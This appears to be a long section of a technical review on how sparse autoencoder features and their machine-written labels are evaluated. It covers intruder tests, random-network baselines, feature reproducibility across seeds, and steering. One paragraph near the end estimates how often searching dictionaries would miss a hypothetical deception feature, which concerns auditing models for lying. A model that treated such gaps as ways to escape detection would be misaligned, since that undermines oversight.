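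A feature can do well on this test even if nobody can put its pattern into words. A bad detection score can mean either that the feature has no clear pattern or that the explainer described the pattern badly. This test distinguishes the two, which are otherwise hard to tell apart.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the snippets came from the highest tenth. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The larger language models mostly scored low on the same features. On a set of 40 features, the two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

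People generally found features easier than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that models don't rely on convoluted patterns people can't see, a reasonable conclusion for most features. But the human graders had designed the test, and they answered few questions per feature. If the true success rate is 65%, a score based on 15 questions has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

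The human intruder scores correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores for the same features and at only 0.50 with detection scores. Some of the difference is noise, but the label-based scores are at best a rough guide to whether a person can see a feature's pattern.

### What the intruder test can miss

Recorded activations determine which snippet is the intruder, so the judge can't raise a score by grading leniently. The judge still has to decide which snippets are alike, and a high score doesn't show that it used the right similarity. For the unit that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop", a judge that relied only on the word "stop" would nearly always find the intruder.

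Features with several meanings can also pass. Take the feature that fires strongly on legal citations and weakly on recipe quantities, with 70% of its activity on citations. If every citation activates it more strongly than any recipe, the top seven tenths contain only citations and the bottom three tenths only recipes. Each question then has four similar snippets and an obvious intruder, so a perfect judge scores 100%. If the two meanings were spread evenly over the range, some questions would have three citations, one recipe and an intruder. The judge would have to guess between the recipe and the intruder, and the expected score would be about 76%.

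A variation on the test could expose the first case. All five snippets activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of the activation range. If a feature had a single meaning and was either on or off, a judge could only guess which snippet was the odd one out. Llama 3.1 70B found a snippet from the lowest tenth among four from the highest 51% of the time. It found a snippet from the highest tenth among four from the lowest only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing, perhaps because the strongest example looks the most typical. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features can't be both on-off switches and limited to one meaning.

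The way the items are built can also give answers away, as it does in fuzzing. The four genuine snippets have their active tokens marked, while the intruder has random tokens marked. If a feature usually fires on several words in a row, scattered marks will identify the intruder whatever the text is about.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for such flaws in an intruder test for a protein model. A leftover cue added about 0.03 to the judge's accuracy of 0.343, and a simple rule did better than the judge on questions without the cue. In 5.8% of the questions, the feature also fired somewhere in the supposed intruder. Most of these questions involved features that fire often, and one such feature had the problem in 22 of its 24 questions.

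### Similarity without a large judge

Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the judge with a small embedding model. For a new snippet $q$, the software compares embeddings and computes

$$\Delta = \text{mean similarity of } q \text{ to activating snippets} - \text{mean similarity of } q \text{ to the others}$$

If $q$ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the activating snippets and 0.4 to the others, $\Delta$ is 0.2, which suggests that $q$ activates the feature too. The final score is an AUC based on these differences.

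The method is fast, but its scores correlated with the human intruder scores at only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude's. Paulo and Belrose think the embedding model gives too little weight to the marked tokens and mostly compares the surrounding text. It would probably do well on a feature for baseball and badly on one for words ending in "-ine". There is no label for the embedding model to favour, but its training still determines which texts count as similar.

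### Human graders who see the machine's answer

People can replace the model in the intruder test, at least for a few dozen features. When they grade labels instead, the model's wording can influence them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes that a person may call a label reasonable without checking whether they would have come up with it. On a five-point scale, people in that study rated the relevance of tags and concepts to a text about 0.4 points higher than the model judge did. The paper concludes that the judge's scores are conservative, but the higher human ratings may also reflect how easily people accept a plausible suggestion.

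Agreement between human raters doesn't show that a description is accurate. In *From Input to Output*, two researchers independently rated the plausibility of descriptions for 40 features, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.87. Both judged the same finished descriptions, so persuasive wording could have misled both.

Kim and colleagues designed their tool to reduce this influence. Reviewers look for a pattern in the activating snippets before they see any machine label, which makes it easier to notice what the explainers missed. A stricter version would have people write their own labels first, then compare them with the machine's.

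The tests get their right answers from different places, and each still depends on something that could be wrong:

| Test | Source of the right answer | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| *FIND* | Programs written by the experimenters | Vicuna runs the word programs and grades the descriptions |
| Concept annotations (Klotz and colleagues) | People's marks on images | The list of concepts, the quality of the marks and the image generator |
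| Published circuits (Haklay and colleagues) | Experts' descriptions | Experts' mistakes, and what the agent and judge remember |
| Swapping heads (Haklay and colleagues) | Changes in the subject model's predictions | The descriptions of the groups go untested |
| Intruder test | Recorded activations | The judge's sense of which snippets are alike |
| Embedding test | Recorded activations | The embedding model's measure of similarity |

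## What high scores say about the decomposition

The intruder test does without labels, but it still takes each feature as the SAE supplied it. A researcher with a well-labelled feature may want to make three different claims:

- The label is accurate, meaning that it predicts when the feature fires.
- The feature is in use, meaning that the subject model computes with it as a unit.
- The dictionary is correct, meaning that the whole set of features divides the activations the way the subject model does.

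Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores are evidence that a label is accurate. Even high scores don't establish that the model uses the feature or that the dictionary is correct, because the same activations can usually be divided in more than one way into features that a label can describe.

### Two describable dictionaries for the same activations

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three shapes in three colours. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

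Suppose each colour and each shape has its own direction of length 1, all at right angles, and the network represents a blue square as the sum of "blue" and "square". Both dictionaries then rebuild every activation exactly, and an ideal judge gives every label full marks:

| | Six features | Nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Typical labels | "blue", "square" | "blue square", "red circle" |
| Label score | 1 | 1 |
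| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active features per shape | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.41 |

The bottom row is $1+1$ for the small dictionary and $\sqrt{2}$ for the large one, which has a single active direction midway between "blue" and "square". Training an SAE with a penalty on the sum of activations will therefore favour the nine combinations, whether or not the network represents a blue square as one thing.

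Now suppose the network's later layers use only the colour. The label "square" is accurate, but the later layers don't use that feature. The "blue square" feature affects the output because it indicates that a square is blue, so it could pass an intervention test. But the nine-feature dictionary divides the activations wrongly, because it has no feature for blue alone.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, list three checks for whether a feature is a meaningful unit. Removing it should remove the concept from the model's output, activating it alone should produce the concept, and the effect should match that concept and no other. For the dictionary as a whole, they discuss identifiability. Suppose a true dictionary $D^*$ and sparse coefficients $z^*$ generate the activations, with a little noise $\epsilon$:

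$$h = D^* z^* + \epsilon$$

The SAE is identifiable if training recovers $D^*$ and $z^*$, apart from the order and scale of the features. The classical guarantees require nearly perpendicular directions, and Barez and colleagues think language models probably don't meet that condition. There may also be no single true dictionary to recover.

### Networks that have learned nothing

If high scores reliably indicated units that the subject model had learned to use, they should fall when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

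They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before any training. The other two replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the start and end of the computation. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

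They trained SAEs on every version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and judged them. In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made no qualitative difference in the two smaller models where the team tried it.

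The control shows that the test can fail, because the judge could not get a high score when words had no consistent relation to activations. A random network keeps that relation consistent, because "papers" always enters as the same vector and passes through the same random weights.

Some labels for features of random networks are clearly true, but others are not. One feature of an untrained model fires on "papers", and its label is about that word. Llama labelled a feature of a fully randomised model as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, although its top examples include "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

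A large change in the dictionary also had little effect on the label scores. In a side experiment on the one-billion-parameter model, the team used a much smaller dictionary with only four active features per token. These SAEs differed clearly from the standard ones in how well they reconstructed the activations, but their label scores were similar.

Other results do show a difference between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues report that random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low and that the gap narrowed as models grew, although they describe the curves for models of 70 to 410 million parameters as similar. According to them, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In chess models, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found much more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones.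 Heap and colleagues suggest that text is a special case, because a meaningful word such as "serendipitous" is also rare, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be. Their experiments cover one family of models, one corpus and one judge.

### A measure that separates trained from random

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in the kind of feature. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activation in the feature's top examples that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

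$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that splits its activation evenly among eight words has an entropy of 3 bits.

In trained models, entropy rose from early layers to late ones, as one would expect if later features respond to ideas that many words can express. In the random versions, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. It was highest in the control, where features fired on many different tokens without any pattern, so high entropy alone does not show that features are meaningful.

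Entropy is more informative when combined with the label score. In random networks, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens usually had worse labels. The trained model also had features that fired on many different tokens but had accurate labels. These features are not visible in the average label score. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, though, since a feature that fires on all punctuation marks also spreads over many tokens.

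### Structure that a random network inherits

Heap and colleagues themselves supply a good reply to the more alarming readings of their result. A random network still transforms its input, and the input has structure. Suppose the embeddings $x$ are sums of a few directions, one for each concept present in the text, so that $x = Dz$ with a sparse $z$. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

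$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse list of concepts $z$ is the same. An SAE trained on the layer's output may therefore find features for concepts that were already in the input.

Real layers are not purely linear, so the team also passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks. The outputs were also sparse, and an SAE could represent the outputs from word vectors sparsely more easily than the word vectors themselves. The team leaves open how much this explains the results for full language models.

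On this account, a high score for a random network's feature can be correct. If the feature really fires on "papers", a label that describes this should score high. The result is a problem only for someone who treats the score as evidence of a learned computation.

To claim more for a feature of a trained model, a researcher would have to show that the feature isn't simply inherited from the input. One way is to look for the same feature in SAEs trained on the embeddings or on a random version of the model. A feature that appears there too may still matter to the trained model, so interventions like those Barez and colleagues recommend would also be necessary. In its Pythia experiment, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* found causal support for fewer than half of the strongly associated features.

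### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the subject model intact and instead randomised the SAE's encoder weights or its decoder directions. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
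- In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights are random and never change, so training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o mini wrote labels for 200 features per SAE and then judged them on 50 activating and 50 random texts. Korznikov and colleagues report a summary accuracy of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. For BatchTopK, a design that fixes the average number of active features, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the ordinary one 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

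No single baseline performed comparably on all the other measures for the same design on Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance measures reconstruction. The probing score measures how well one feature identifies a concept, such as the topic of a news story. The editing score measures how well a change to the features alters one fact, such as a city's country, without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
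|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. The paper's headline figures, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, come from different baselines. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per comparison, real differences in the rest may have been too small to detect.

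The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can move any feature from almost no alignment with a chosen direction to a cosine of about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen feature has a negligible chance of aligning closely with an arbitrary true feature, but partial alignment may be enough for many purposes.

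Label scores depend only on when a feature fires, and freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn that. The experiment shows that features can have excellent labels while the directions the SAE assigns to them stay fairly close to random ones, so high label scores are not evidence of a correct dictionary. It doesn't show that random firing patterns are usually easy to label, because most features did badly with a frozen encoder, which is the stricter baseline for these scores.

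### Scores relative to a baseline

Given these results, it is more sensible to report how far a label score exceeds that of a suitable baseline than to give up label scores. Korznikov and colleagues agree, and say that an SAE that clearly beat their baselines would be stronger evidence of real feature learning. Some measures already show a clear gap. In the image benchmark of Klotz and colleagues, the response to edited images fell to nearly zero without training.

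For label scores, the gaps are so small that the size of the test matters. Suppose scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 200 features per SAE, the difference between two averages has a standard error of $0.1 \times \sqrt{2/200} = 0.01$. A gap of 0.02 is about two standard errors, before allowing for variation between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues ran the label test only once, so we can't tell from their data whether the gap is real. A convincing comparison would need several runs and more features, all tested with the same judge and the same kind of items.

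The right baseline depends on the claim being tested. Shuffled labels show whether the judge uses the labels, a random subject model shows whether the features depend on anything the model learned, and a partly frozen SAE shows whether they depend on what the SAE learned. Average scores can also hide important differences between features. Heap and colleagues found similar averages for trained and random models, even though only the trained models had well-labelled features that fired on many tokens. Zhang and Wang found slightly lower scores among the features that contribute most to the activations.

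Even a score far above a random baseline would not show that the dictionary is correct. In the example of coloured shapes, both dictionaries might score that high, because both describe something the network has learned.

### Recovering planted features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, for which they knew the right dictionary. They built these activations from 3,200 features with random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. Each SAE had the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

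When all the planted features were equally common, a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE), which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200.

In a more realistic version, the rarest features were active about 3 times in a million and the most common about 6 times in 100. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Rare features barely affect the average reconstruction error, so training does little to ensure they are learned correctly.

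The planted features have no names, so this experiment tests reconstruction rather than labels. The percentages may also not carry over to real models. If directions are random, the combined overlap of 20 active features with any other is typically about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$, compared with $\sqrt{160/2304} \approx 0.26$ for the 160 active features in the Gemma experiments. This makes the artificial features harder to separate, although correlations between real features may cause other difficulties. The other designs failed on the version with equal frequencies even though it was solvable, as TopK's near-perfect result shows. On real activations, TopK had no such advantage, and its restricted versions again came close to the fully trained one.

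### Different seeds, different features

Nobody knows the right dictionary for a real model, but researchers can check whether repeated training produces the same one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

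In an SAE with about 33,000 features on Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% in an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. In a comparison of nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

Features that appeared in more runs had higher detection scores on average, so the scores carry some information about reproducibility. But many features that appeared in only one run also scored well. One had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a score of 0.865. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and a vague label about characters inside longer words. If the high score meant that the subject model's activations required this feature, the other SAE should have learned it too.

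Overlap between runs was higher for smaller dictionaries, longer training, and older ReLU designs, which penalise the sum of activations. Earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found that runs shared more than 90% of their features. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct, because every run might learn "blue square" and the other eight combinations instead of separate colours and shapes.

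More training data makes features more reproducible without steadily raising label scores. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Label scores varied from one setting to another, and the smaller amounts of data often gave higher ones. (Two of the three matched pairs that the paper prints have identical index numbers, so the runs probably shared their initial weights, and runs with different seeds might agree less.)

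The same study also trained SAEs on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible, instead of on a random sample. This raised label scores in 79% of the comparisons, but the random sample gave better reconstruction. A researcher who used label scores to choose between these SAEs would often pick the one worse at reconstructing the subject model's ordinary activations.

More data alone can't guarantee a unique set of features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will end up with the same features as one trained on all of it as the total grows. One condition is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. If two dictionaries with different features are equally good solutions, no amount of data will rule either one out.

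### Features that come apart

Dictionary size also changes the features. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. The SAE with 1,536 features, for example, had one for "make sure" that the SAE with 768 lacked.

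Larger dictionaries have a different problem, as their features often seem to combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one, to see whether a smaller set of parts could rebuild them. The second SAE used an average of about four of its 2,304 parts for each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

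In a test of the decompositions, GPT-4o mini was given the labels of a feature's parts and picked the feature's own label from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This result is partly circular, since GPT-4o mini had also written the labels. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the features' directions, so they left out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Even a perfect decomposition of an Einstein feature into "scientist" and "German" wouldn't show that the subject model computes with those parts instead of with Einstein as a whole. The experiments are still good evidence against the idea that one dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features.

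### A useful dictionary need not be unique

People can describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, or by its hue, saturation and brightness. Both descriptions are true, and the better one depends on the task. Leask and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose, similarly defend SAEs as practical tools rather than inventories of what a model really contains. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition".

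The strongest support for this view comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and counted how often each feature reappeared, matching features by decoder direction alone. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

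Removing the unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones did, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they fire. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. Stable features also had better detection scores, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores.

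Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed, so they were not simply noise either. Many sets of directions can cover the same region. In four dimensions, for instance, two sets of four perpendicular directions can be arranged so that the cosine between any direction in one set and any direction in the other is 0.5 or −0.5. No feature would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7, yet both sets can rebuild the same activations.

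A low rate of shared features doesn't mean that an SAE has missed most of the information. But someone who relies on this defence needs evidence that their conclusion holds with a different dictionary. If a study traces a model's answer to a feature for legal citations, the researcher should repeat the analysis using SAEs with other seeds and sizes and check whether the explanation stays the same. Alternatively, researchers can pool features from several runs and build a new SAE from those that reappear most often. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this, the new SAE rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary one after brief further training.

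The defence doesn't apply to uses that need a complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could enumerate all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. Suppose a feature for deception appears in 30% of training runs, independently each time. Searching one dictionary would miss it 70% of the time, and searching five would miss it $0.7^5 \approx 17\%$ of the time. Good labels on the features that did appear would not reduce that risk.

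### Whether better-labelled SAEs steer better

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether label scores predict how useful an SAE is for steering, which means amplifying a feature to change what the model writes. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They then compared each SAE's average label score with its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2. A language model set the steering score by rating whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

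Across SAEs, the rank correlation between label quality and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This is Kendall's coefficient, the share of SAE pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear association among the least sparse.

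Steering without selecting features worked poorly for all three models, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17. Wang and colleagues therefore selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average on Gemma 2 2B from 0.13 to 0.33. They found a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's label score and its gain from the selection, and concluded that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the features that steer best.

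That conclusion goes too far, because the interval for the correlation includes zero and the gain is a percentage of the SAE's original steering score, which makes a large gain harder for SAEs that already steered well. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.20 gains 100%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.35 gains only 75%, even though its score rose by more and ended higher. The relevant test would compare label scores with steering scores after the selection.

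The study also compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether features with better labels are better for steering than others in the same SAE. Paulo and colleagues compared fuzzing and intervention scores within a single SAE, but they used a different label for each score. Scoring the same label both ways, on features from one SAE, would show more directly whether a label that predicts when a feature fires also helps predict what the feature can do.
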